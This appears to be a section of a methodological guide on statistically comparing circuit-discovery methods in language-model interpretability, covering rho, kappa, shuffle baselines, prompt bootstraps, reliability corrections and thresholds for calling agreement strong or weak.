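| Head | Rank under A | Rank under B | Rho without this head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.96 |
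| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.75 |

With all eight heads, Σd² is 22 and rho is 0.738, which just passes the 5% level. Removing any one head raises the critical value to 0.786, and seven of the eight reduced lists fall below it. This is partly because the lists are shorter. Removing head 1, for example, leaves the remaining rank differences unchanged, but with seven heads the same Σd² of 22 gives a rho of only 0.61.

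Without head 4, the methods disagree only about the order of heads 2 and 3, and rho is 0.96. Dropping head 4 and reporting that value would be misleading, because the only reason to remove it is the disagreement. It is more useful to find out why method B ranks head 4 last. If B ranks by signed scores and A by magnitudes, a head that works against the behaviour would produce this pattern.

The corresponding check for kappa is to replace one head in a circuit with another, which keeps the circuit size k the same. If the swap adds or removes one shared component, kappa changes by n/[k(n − k)]. That is 0.44 for k = 3 heads out of n = 12, 0.27 for six out of 16, and 0.06 for 20 out of 144. When the heads just above and below the cut-off have nearly equal scores, a report of kappa for a small model should also give the value after swapping those two heads.

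### Shuffling within layers

The ordinary shuffle assumes that any score could have belonged to any component. This doesn't hold for heads in different layers, because they receive different inputs and have different numbers of layers after them. In Rai and Ganguly's classifier, three of the four heads with no statistically significant ablation effect are in the third of the four layers. Their circuit contains two heads from the first layer, three from the second, none from the third and one from the fourth. Two methods could therefore have a high overlap just because they agree on which layers matter.

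A restricted shuffle reassigns scores only among heads in the same layer. This keeps each method's pattern of scores across layers, so the test checks whether the methods agree more than those patterns alone would produce.

To extend the example, suppose the second method's circuit also has two, three, zero and one heads in the four layers. Keeping these counts fixed reduces the number of possible circuits from 8,008 to 6 · 4 · 1 · 4 = 96. A random circuit from this set shares 3.5 heads with the ablation circuit on average, compared with 2.25 under the ordinary shuffle. The probability of sharing at least four heads is now 45/96, or 47%, and the probability of sharing at least five is 11/96, or 11%. Five shared heads, which looked convincing under the ordinary shuffle, are therefore no longer strong evidence against chance. Only a perfect match, with p = 1/96, is significant at the 5% level.

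The restriction removes the agreement that comes from depth, but it also leaves so few arrangements that real agreement within layers may go undetected. A compromise is to shuffle within the first two layers and within the last two, which leaves 448 circuits and a 5.1% chance of sharing at least five heads. The p-value for the same overlap is 0.8%, 5.1% or 11% depending on the shuffle, so the researcher should choose the grouping before looking at the result.

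Shuffling within layers allows more arrangements for rho, because the four heads in each layer can be ordered in 24 ways, which gives 24⁴ = 331,776 arrangements across the four layers. MLP blocks can't be tested this way, because each layer has only one block and the shuffle changes nothing.

### Getting more out of a small model

One remedy is to score finer units, such as the connections between components. Pythia-70M, a small language model, has 48 heads but 1,324 connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG on this model with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. ACDC's circuits contained about 31% of the connections, and EAP-IG circuits of the same size had a Jaccard index of 0.60 with them. That corresponds to about 307 shared connections out of 409 in each circuit, compared with 126 expected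 by chance, and to a kappa of roughly 0.64.

The overlap is far larger than shuffling individual connections would produce, but that shuffle is too lenient a test. All the connections leaving a head carry the same output, so a method that scores a head as important will tend to select several of its connections together. Reassigning each head's connections as a block would account for this, but it would again leave only a small number of units. Finer units are most useful when the research question is about the connections themselves.

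Another option is to pool several tasks. Twelve heads scored on five tasks give 60 pairs of scores, but these are not 60 independent observations, because a head that matters for one task often matters for others. Shuffling each task separately ignores this and makes the p-value too small. A better test computes rho within each task, averages the five values, and reassigns the heads the same way in every task for each shuffle. The average is less noisy than a single rho, but adding tasks doesn't increase the number of possible arrangements. Four heads have only 24, so p can't fall below 1/24 however many tasks the researcher adds.

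Separately trained models do add arrangements, since the researcher can shuffle each model's heads independently. Two models with four heads each give 24² = 576 arrangements. The researcher still has to compute rho within each model, because a single pooled rho can be badly misleading. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models and correlated each circuit's size, as a fraction of the model's connections, with the fraction of the circuit's connections that recurred under every input condition they tried. Rho was 0.96 across all the circuits but averaged 0.01 within each model. Both properties are high in the smallest model and low in the largest, which is enough to produce the pooled correlation. These properties are not importance scores, but pooling importance scores would have the same effect if one task or model had higher scores under both methods.

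With a handful of components, printing both lists in full, with the scores, may be most informative. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* already calls for reporting both methods' component lists and interpreting any disagreement. The template in Mechanistic Validity's *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* adds each method's cut-off and circuit size. Under that template, a Jaccard index of 0.5 for at least one pair of methods counts as convergence. Two circuits of three heads that share two have a Jaccard index of exactly 0.5, and so do two circuits of six that share four. Unrelated methods would reach the first overlap 13% of the time among 12 heads and the second 9% of the time among 16, and more often if there are several pairs to choose from. A reader who has the lists and knows n can calculate these chances and see which heads the methods disagree about.

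## Separating disagreement from noise in the prompts

Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, or because neither has enough prompts to score the components precisely. To tell which, a researcher has to know how much each method's own results change when the prompts change.

### What is random

The confidence interval for rho in the previous section treats the components as a sample, so it estimates how much rho would change with other components of the same kind. When a researcher has scored every head in a model, the heads are the whole population and only the prompts are a sample. Another thousand sentences about Mary and John would give slightly different scores. An interval over prompts estimates how much rho would change with other prompts in the same model, which is usually what matters for a claim about a circuit.

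Research on automatic summarization has the same problem. Researchers score several summarization systems on a set of documents with two metrics and correlate the results. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes bootstraps that resample the documents, the systems, or both. For circuits, the components correspond to the systems and the prompts to the documents.

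The choice of what to resample determines whether more data will help. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) computed intervals from only the human-annotated documents and then from the full test sets. The extra documents narrowed the intervals by 14% and 12% when both systems and documents were resampled, but by just 1% and 6% when only systems were. Similarly, adding prompts does little to narrow an interval computed by resampling only heads.

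### The prompt bootstrap

For each method, the researcher needs a table with one row per prompt pair and one column per component. The procedure is then:

1. Draw as many prompt pairs as the original set contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Average each method's scores over the drawn pairs.
3. Rank the components and compute rho.
4. Rebuild both circuits with the original cut-off rule and compute kappa.
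5. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the rhos and of the kappas.

Step 4 has to include any search for the right circuit size, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the cut-off. Methods that average scores over prompts need no further model runs, but mask learning and ACDC have to run again on every resample.

If both methods used the same prompts, they should also use the same resamples of those prompts, as the two metrics do in the summarization paper's algorithm. A prompt on which a head has an unusually large effect is likely to raise that head's score under both methods. Separate draws would break this link, so they are appropriate only if each method had its own prompts.

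Prompts built from the same template are not independent. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) gives the example of test data in which each speaker contributes several samples. Ignoring the correlation between those samples makes the confidence intervals too narrow. A researcher with 1,000 prompts from 15 templates should therefore resample whole templates, although 15 is a small number to resample from.

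Bootstrapped correlations also tend to be too low, because each resample adds new noise to scores that are already noisy. For example, if noise makes up 40% of the variance in method A's scores and 30% in method B's, the two kinds of noise are unrelated, and the observed correlation is 0.50, the bootstrapped correlations will centre on 0.50/√(1.4 · 1.3) = 0.37. A large gap between the observed correlation and the centre of the bootstrapped correlations is a sign that the scores need more prompts.

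### Split-half reliability

To estimate a method's reliability, a researcher splits the prompts into two random halves, scores every component on each half, and correlates the two lists of scores. Averaging over many splits makes the result less dependent on any one split. Weight analysis uses no prompts, so its reliability in this sense is 1.

The correlation between halves understates the reliability of the full set, which has twice as many prompts. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If r is the current reliability and the researcher multiplies the number of prompts by g, then

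new reliability = g · r / (1 + (g − 1) · r)

Averaging over g times as many prompts divides the noise variance by g and leaves the real differences between components unchanged. If scores from two halves of the prompts have a correlation of 0.43, the full set (g = 2) has a reliability of 0.86/1.43 = 0.60. Raising that to 0.90 would take six times as many prompts. This calculation assumes that the new prompts are like the old ones, so it can't predict reliability when a researcher adds new templates.

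The same formula, unlike Nogueira and colleagues' stability measure, predicts how strongly two averaged rankings would correlate. If ten rankings correlate with each other at 0.5 on average, their average would correlate at 0.91 with the average of ten new ones. For random rankings, the predicted correlation is zero.

Split-half reliability should use the same coefficient as the comparison between methods, because scores from the two halves of the prompts can have a Pearson correlation near 1 and still have a low Spearman correlation.

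### Correcting for unreliable scores

Noise lowers the correlation between two methods. As *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* explains, independent errors cancel on average in the covariance, which is the top of the correlation formula, but they still inflate the variances underneath. Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses this:

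corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A · reliability of B)

Suppose the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. The square root of their product is 0.65, so even two methods that agree perfectly apart from noise would have an expected correlation of only 0.65. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.50 by 0.65 corrects it for noise and gives 0.77. The methods agree much better than they first appeared to, but noise does not account for all of their disagreement.

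The corrected value can be very imprecise. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated realistic psychological data with a true correlation of 0.80, and its corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a standard error that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities. If c is the observed correlation, a and b are the reliabilities, and each s is the standard error of the quantity in its subscript, then

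squared standard error = s_c²/(ab) + c²/(4ab) · (s_a²/a² + s_b²/b²)

If the 0.50, 0.6 and 0.7 above had standard errors of 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05, the standard error of the corrected 0.77 would be 0.12. Its 95% interval would run from 0.54 to 1.00, compared with 0.36 to 0.64 for the uncorrected correlation. The formula assumes that the three estimates are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from the same prompts.

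In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker repeats Muchinsky's warning that corrected correlations are unsuitable for hypothesis tests and no substitute for precise measurement. A paper that gives a corrected correlation should also give the uncorrected one and the reliabilities of both measures.

Spearman derived the correction for Pearson's correlation. Researchers also apply it to rho, as *The reliability paradox* does for cognitive tests taken by about 100 people, but noise doesn't affect all ranks equally. A small error can move a weak head past dozens of others but leave the top head in first place. *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations* (Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler, 2018) derives conditions under which noise pulls rho and Kendall's tau towards zero, and offers a separate correction based on an approximation for small errors. In simulations and Swedish income data,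 this correction reduced the mean squared error by 50% to 85% with samples of 1,000. With only 144 heads, a corrected rho is a rough guide at best.

### When both methods use the same prompts

Spearman's correction also requires the errors of the two methods to be independent, but using the same prompts for both can make their errors strongly correlated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that correlated errors can raise or lower a correlation, and that Spearman's formula holds only for uncorrelated, additive errors.

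Take the same reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, but suppose that the true correlation is 0.40 and the errors correlate at 0.7. The expected observed correlation is

0.40 · √(0.6 · 0.7) + 0.7 · √(0.4 · 0.3) = 0.26 + 0.24 = 0.50

Spearman's formula would again give 0.77, almost twice the true value. Errors this strongly correlated are plausible for activation patching and attribution patching, because both estimate the same effect on each prompt. The problem doesn't arise when one of the methods is weight analysis.

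The remedy is to correlate the methods across halves. Let A1 and A2 be method A's scores on the two halves of the prompts, and B1 and B2 method B's. Then

corrected correlation = √[r(A1, B2) · r(A2, B1)] / √[r(A1, A2) · r(B1, B2)]

Every correlation in this formula compares scores from different halves of the prompts. The yeast study cited above uses a similar estimator but also includes the pairs A1, B1 and A2, B2, which is safe only if the methods' errors are unrelated within each half. The Spearman–Brown step is unnecessary because every score is computed from half of the prompts.

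In the example, scores from the two halves of the prompts correlate at about 0.43 for method A and 0.54 for method B, and the methods correlate at 0.19 across halves. Dividing 0.19 by 0.48, the geometric mean of the first two correlations, gives the correct value of 0.40. Within a single half, the two methods would correlate at 0.55, compared with 0.50 on the full set. If agreement between two methods falls as a researcher adds prompts, shared noise is a likely cause.

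### The same check for circuits

For a first look, the researcher can use kappa without a correction formula. The researcher builds a circuit from each half of the prompts with each method, then compares the kappa between methods with the kappa between each method's own two circuits.

In a constructed example, methods A and B each select a 20-head circuit in GPT-2 small from each half of the prompts. Method A's two circuits share 15 heads, for a kappa of 0.71, and method B's share 16, for a kappa of 0.77. If A's circuit from one half shares 14 heads with B's from the other, kappa is 0.65, and the methods agree with each other nearly as well as each agrees with itself. If those circuits share only nine heads, kappa is 0.36, and noise in the prompts can't explain most of the difference.

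Kappa is a Pearson correlation when the circuits are equal in size, so Spearman's formula can also be applied to it, which would raise the 0.36 to 0.49. But the 0.49 would estimate the correlation between heads' chances of selection under the two methods, not the kappa that the methods would reach with unlimited prompts.

### How much circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured this kind of variation for circuits made of connections. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun.

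In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. For plain edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts makes the error ten times smaller than for a single prompt, but an error of 5% or 10% can still change which connections enter the circuit when many have nearly equal scores around the cut-off.

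They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits from the same column.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
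| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject-verb | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject-verb | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |

The bootstrap average is 0.56. At that value, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections, even though the model, task and method are all the same. Li and Subramani's 0.23 between two different methods is much lower, but they scored components in other models, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of that disagreement was noise.

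The bootstrap gives the lowest overlap, which is odd because bootstrap resamples have many prompts in common, and this should make their circuits more alike. New datasets contain sampling noise too, yet Méloux and colleagues take the result to mean that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. Even if a method's scores were pure noise, the scores from two resamples would correlate at about 0.5, because both would contain the noise of the original sample. The datasets probably differed in some other way, such as size. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, the bootstrap circuits gave a different output from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Because the bootstrap circuits reproduce the model so poorly, we can infer little from their instability about circuits that work.

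Méloux and colleagues also found a large effect when they kept the data fixed and varied the scoring formula, the way of combining prompts and the type of patching. For the instruction-following model on indirect object identification, the seven resulting circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, and five of them had a Jaccard index below 0.3 with the median circuit. Mahale found on a larger scale that changing the settings had a large effect.

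They recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, along with the variation in how well the circuits match the model. They also ask researchers to justify their chosen settings and test how the circuit changes with the type or strength of the corruption. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its Jaccard index is above 0.8.

Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes the 0.8 threshold under the bootstrap, and the paper's table of settings lists a circuit with a single connection for that case. The threshold is also strict for small circuits. Two seven-connection circuits that differ in one connection have a Jaccard index of 0.75, and circuits need at least ten connections to stay above 0.8 after one swap.

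### Building stability into the search

A simple response to unstable circuits is to keep only the components that a method selects repeatedly. In *Induction Meets Biology*, a study of how protein models detect repeated sequences, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) analyzed only the heads that appeared consistently across several discovery runs. This left 149 of the 1,152 heads in the model ESM-3.

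Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the evidence shows that the method selects it with probability above a threshold τ, and stays out if the method omits it with probability above τ. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which in practice also leaves the component out.

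With 99.9% confidence, the decisions on all other components would survive any r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The value of r is 1 when τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, and 50 when τ = 0.90 and p = 0.99. The guarantee applies to the certified procedure, not to a single run of the original method.

On GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched EAP-IG's perfect accuracy on ordinary test prompts with far fewer connections:

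| Task | EAP-IG | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification | 30% of connections | 12.9% |
| Harder version of the same task | 20% | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4% | 1.0% |

Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of p and τ for each task and reported the best. The large values of r are also less impressive because the datasets had only 100 training prompts. With p = 0.99, each run kept one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none unless the procedure draws again.

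In the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits raised accuracy from 83% to 95% on ordinary photographs and from 60% to 94% on unusually difficult ones. But the full model gets only 7% of the difficult images right, so these circuits do not reproduce its behaviour. Each circuit is specific to one class of object and is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit biased towards its own class would score well.

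The extra computation can be small if each image's scores are stored and reused. Finding one ResNet-101 circuit took 1.0 second and 1,000 separate runs took 1,007 seconds, but reusing stored scores cut this to 2.4 seconds. The saving depends on having a method that scores examples separately. Larger guarantees also require more data. With 50 images per class, accuracy fell sharply once r went much above 3, and the procedure abstained on 50% to 75% of components. With 1,000 images, certified circuits outperformed the ordinary ones even at r = 59.

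Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds and found an average Jaccard index of 0.973 between the resulting circuits. This shows that 1,000 random deletions are enough to get a consistent circuit from the same images. The runs didn't test whether new images would give the same circuit.

Certification could help in comparing methods, because if one method's certified circuit includes a head and the other's certifiably excludes it, a few unusual prompts can't be the reason. A researcher who computes kappa on such circuits has to decide how to treat the heads on which certification abstains. Dropping these borderline heads will usually raise kappa, so the report should state how many were dropped.

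## Choosing thresholds for strong and weak agreement

Mechanistic Validity treats a rho above 0.8 as strong, one from 0.5 to 0.8 as moderate and one below 0.5 as weak. It calls a kappa above 0.8 near-perfect, one above 0.6 substantial and one below 0.4 poor, but gives no label for values from 0.4 to 0.6. Two methods with a rho of 0.45 and a kappa of 0.65 would therefore have weak agreement by the first measure and substantial agreement by the second. The paper gives no source for these thresholds, but the kappa labels closely resemble scales that researchers have used for decades to judge agreement between people.

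### Where the labels come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, divided kappa into six bands, from "poor" below zero to "almost perfect" above 0.80. They wanted consistent wording for one example, in which two neurologists sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the 149 patients from Winnipeg and 48% of the 69 from New Orleans. The corresponding kappas are about 0.21 and 0.30, both in the "fair" band.

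Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, prefers Altman's later version, partly because "almost perfect" seems too good to be true. Fleiss's later scale has three bands: poor below 0.40, fair to good up to 0.75, and excellent above that. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* criticizes the middle band for grouping 0.4, which few people would accept, with 0.75, which many would. Mechanistic Validity's kappa scale looks like a mixture, because its upper limits match Landis and Koch's and its lower limit matches Fleiss's.

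McHugh's labels, listed in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability in the context of "Sysmex UN2000 detection…"*, are stricter. She objects that calling 0.61 "substantial" could mislead a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. However, a kappa of 0.61 does not mean that 39% of decisions differ. In the earlier constructed example, the two 20-head circuits have a kappa of only 0.54, but the methods make the same decision on 89% of heads.

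Krippendorff's cut-offs are also strict. They apply to the coefficient alpha, which *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) recommends for use with measuring instruments as well as human raters. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. For two circuits of equal size, alpha is almost the same as kappa. Both are 0.54 in the 20-head example, which is below the 0.667 minimum.

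Conventions for correlations vary just as much. *Convergent validity of 12-item World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS 2.0)*, a study of people with neck pain, states that no thresholds are commonly recommended. It uses a Quinnipiac University scale on which 0.40 to 0.69 is strong, then repeats the analysis with a scale by Dancey and Reidy, on which the same range is moderate. *Olfactory–gustatory simultaneity judgments*, a study of smell and taste, applies two scales to the same values of rho: Dancey and Reidy's, on which 0.5 is moderate, and Cohen's, on which it is large.

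*The climate comfort assessment for tourism purposes in Borobudur Temple Indonesia* treats values up to 0.30 as negligible, although 0.30 is moderate on Cohen's scale. "Very strong" begins at 0.70 on the Quinnipiac scale and at 0.90 in *The start of sexual health curriculum development and evaluation at Stellenbosch University*.

The table shows what each scale calls the same five values.

| Scale | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
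| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Kappa or alpha** | | | | | |
| Mechanistic Validity | poor | no label | substantial | substantial | near-perfect |
| Landis and Koch | fair | moderate | substantial | substantial | almost perfect |
| Altman | fair | moderate | good | good | very good |
| Fleiss | poor | fair to good | fair to good | excellent | excellent |
| McHugh | minimal | weak | moderate | moderate | strong |
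| Krippendorff (alpha) | discard | discard | discard | tentative | reliable |
| **Correlation** | | | | | |
| Mechanistic Validity | weak | moderate | moderate | moderate | strong |
| Cohen | moderate | large | large | large | large |
| Dancey and Reidy | weak | moderate | moderate | strong | strong |
| Quinnipiac | moderate | strong | strong | very strong | very strong |

Li and Subramani's mean rho of 0.36 is therefore either weak or moderate, depending on the scale.

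### Whether the labels suit model components

The kappa scales were made for human raters who follow the same instructions, so any disagreement between raters counts as an error. Two scoring methods can disagree because they measure different effects, as ablation and patching may have done for Rai and Ganguly's head L1H3. In that case, a "poor" kappa doesn't mean that either method is flawed.

The size of the circuit also changes what a given kappa requires. Bland gives a simple model of this. Suppose that a fraction p of the components truly belong to the circuit, and that each method is right about each component with probability q. If the two methods' errors are independent,

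kappa = p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²]

With q = 0.95, kappa is 0.81 if half of the components belong to the circuit, 0.67 if 20 of 144 do, and 0.45 if 5% do. Landis and Koch's labels for these values are "almost perfect", "substantial" and "moderate", even though the methods are equally accurate in all three cases.

Bland's model lets the number of selected components vary. The effect is larger with a fixed k, because every wrong inclusion then displaces a correct one. To reach a kappa of 0.6, each method must classify about 89% of components correctly if the circuit is half of the model, but about 98% if it is 5%. "Substantial" agreement is therefore much harder to achieve for small circuits than for large ones. This isn't a defect in kappa, since a few errors can ruin a small circuit.

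Fixed labels also don't account for sampling error. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* reports simulations in which random ratings were sometimes labeled "Excellent". A coefficient of 0.50 is "moderate" on the usual scales, but with two raters, two categories and ten subjects it isn't statistically significant. The chapter proposes calculating the probability that the true value lies in each band of the scale, then adding the probabilities from the top band down until the total exceeds 95%. The coefficient gets the label of the band where this happens.

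For the two 20-head circuits that share 12 heads, Bland's approximate formula for the standard error of kappa is

√[observed(1 − observed) / (n(1 − expected)²)] = 0.11

With a kappa of 0.54, the true value has about an 89% probability of being above 0.40 and an over 99% probability of being above 0.20. The label therefore drops from "moderate" to "fair". If the circuits were chosen from all the heads in the model, the prompt bootstrap gives better estimates of these probabilities.

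Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, advise against using Landis and Koch's labels at all. They note that an agreement of 0.70 might be fine for recreational runners' heart rates but too low for a medical decision. They also object that researchers apply labels designed for kappa to other statistics, and that the labels hide uncertainty, since a value of 0.71 is "substantial" whether its confidence interval starts at 0.69 or at 0.49. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, concedes that any replacement scale would also be subjective and recommends that researchers justify the one they use.

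### The Jaccard threshold of 0.5

Mechanistic Validity also passes a pair of circuits if their Jaccard index is at least 0.5, a threshold it describes as reasonable for circuits of up to 20 components. Two 12-component circuits that share eight components just pass, since 8/16 is 0.5. If the circuits are drawn from 144 components, their kappa is 0.64, and two random circuits of the same size would share at least eight components less than once in ten million tries. If they are drawn from only 24 components, kappa is 0.33, and random circuits would share at least eight 11% of the time.

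When the circuits are equal in size, a Jaccard index of 0.5 means that they share two thirds of their components. Substituting this into the short formula for kappa gives

kappa = (2/3 − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

This kappa is above 0.6 only if the circuit contains less than a sixth of the components, and below 0.4 if it contains more than 44% of them. The 20-component limit keeps the two rules consistent for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, because 20 is less than a sixth of 144. The limit doesn't help in a small model such as Rai and Ganguly's classifier, where two six-head circuits can pass with a kappa of 0.47.

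A Jaccard index of 0.5 is far above chance for small circuits. Two random 12-head circuits in GPT-2 small would share one head on average, for an index of about 0.04. Vanbelle and colleagues repeat a warning that an index of 0.5 or less is no better than a coin flip, which is too harsh for circuits this small. The warning is based on the fact that, at such an index, when either observer gives a positive rating, the chance that both do is at most one half.

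Mechanistic Validity's pages also set different thresholds for strong agreement. One page requires a Jaccard index above 0.6 and another requires at least 0.7, so 0.65 is strong on the first and moderate on the second. The second page's template gives a pass if at least one pair of methods reaches 0.5, and a verdict of "underdetermined" if any pair falls below 0.1. The project's circuit for indirect object identification qualifies for both, with an estimated index of 0.67 between activation patching and weight analysis but about 0 between weight analysis and edge attribution patching.

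The template's selection rules can also make a pass impossible. For edge attribution patching, the template selects the top fifth of the heads, about 29 in GPT-2 small. For activation patching, it selects every head whose effect is at least 10% of the full model's metric. If only eight heads meet that standard, the Jaccard index can't exceed 8/29, or about 0.28, even if both methods rank the heads identically.

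### The case for fixed labels

If a framework defines "strong" agreement before anyone runs an experiment, researchers can't lower the standard after a disappointing result. Fixed labels also let readers compare papers without learning a new scale each time. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* argues that long experience with kappa supports Landis and Koch's scale, and that the choice of scale matters less than how researchers use it.

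That experience comes from human raters, so it provides little evidence that the same thresholds suit circuits. Protection against choosing thresholds after seeing the results is more useful, but any thresholds set in advance would provide it. Results with the same label are also less comparable than they appear, because the label can describe a result that is nearly impossible by chance in one model and fairly likely in another.

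### Reading a value between two anchors

An alternative is to compare each value with two anchors from the same data. The lower anchor is the average of the shuffled baseline, which is the agreement expected from unrelated scores. The upper anchor is each method's agreement with itself on fresh prompts. Some medical studies collect equivalent data. Vanbelle and colleagues describe designs in which the same observers assess the same patients several times, to measure agreement both within and between observers.

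The procedure builds on the split-half checks in the previous section:

1. Score the components and build a circuit with each method on each half of the prompts.
2. Take the geometric mean of the two methods' agreement with themselves across the halves. This is the upper anchor.
3. Average the two values for the agreement between A on one half and B on the other. This is the observed agreement.
4. Shuffle one method's scores many times, repeat step 3 each time, and average the results. This is the lower anchor.
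5. Calculate the position of the observed agreement:

position = (observed − lower anchor) / (upper anchor − lower anchor)

A position of 0 means the methods agree no better than shuffled scores would, and a position of 1 means they agree with each other as well as each agrees with itself.

With an ordinary shuffle, the lower anchor is zero for both rho and kappa, so the position for rho is essentially the corrected correlation across halves from the previous section. The lower anchor matters more when the researcher shuffles within layers, because agreement about depth then raises it above zero.

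In the constructed example below, methods A and B score GPT-2 small's 144 heads for two behaviours. For each behaviour, each method produces a 20-head circuit from each half of the data. A's two circuits share 16 heads for both behaviours, and B's share 15. A's and B's circuits from opposite halves share 14 heads for the first behaviour and eight for the second.

| | First behaviour, rho | First behaviour, kappa | Second behaviour, rho | Second behaviour, kappa |
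| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A with itself | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| B with itself | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Upper anchor | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| A with B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Lower anchor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

All four observed values are well above chance. Fewer than 5% of ordinary shuffles give a rho above 0.14, and fewer than 5% give six or more shared heads.

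For the first behaviour, rho is weak but kappa is substantial under the fixed labels. Comparing both values with the anchors largely removes this conflict. Neither method can reproduce its own full ranking on fresh prompts, probably because most heads have tiny effects whose order is mostly noise. A rho of 0.45 is therefore close to the highest these scores allow. The circuits are more stable, and the two methods agree on them nearly as well as each agrees with itself on fresh prompts.

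For the second behaviour, the labels conflict in the other direction, since rho is strong but kappa is poor. The anchors don't resolve this conflict. Both methods produce stable circuits, but they select mostly different heads.

Shuffling scores within layers helps explain the high rho. Suppose the shuffle gives an average rho of 0.75 and an average overlap of five heads, which is a kappa of 0.13. Against this baseline, the position for rho falls from 0.94 to 0.67, and the position for kappa falls from 0.41 to 0.29. Most of the raw rho came from agreement about which layers matter. A claim about which heads form the circuit should therefore rest on kappa, and the paper should list the heads that only one method selected.

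The main weakness of this reading is its leniency towards noisy methods. If each method barely agrees with itself, a small observed value can have a position near 1. The position is also imprecise when the anchors are close together, and chance can push it above 1. For kappa, the upper anchor isn't a strict ceiling, so the position is only a rough guide. Papers should report the observed value, both anchors and the position. If the upper anchor is close to the lower one, the researcher needs more prompts before the comparison can show anything.

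### What to decide before seeing the scores

The anchors have to come from the data, but researchers can choose the standard for judging the position without it. Mechanistic Validity has a useful rule that researchers making claims about circuits should name the metric, threshold and dataset before collecting evidence, and disclose it if they named them afterwards. According to Mechanistic Validity, no published circuit paper was known to have stated such a condition in advance as of May 2026.

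For a comparison of two methods, the researcher should fix the following beforehand:

- which components to compare, and whether to use signed scores or magnitudes
- the circuit size k, or the rule that determines it
- whether rho or kappa decides the question, and what to conclude if they conflict
- whether to shuffle across the whole model or within layers
- the lowest position that will count as agreement, and the position below which the methods will count as disagreeing
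- the prompts, including how many and from which templates

A plan for the example might use kappa at k = 20, with a within-layer shuffle as the baseline. The methods would count as agreeing on the circuit if kappa has a position of at least 0.7 and exceeds the kappa values from 95% of the shuffles. They would count as disagreeing if the position is below 0.4, and results in between would be inconclusive. Under this plan, the second behaviour's position of 0.29 would count as disagreement.

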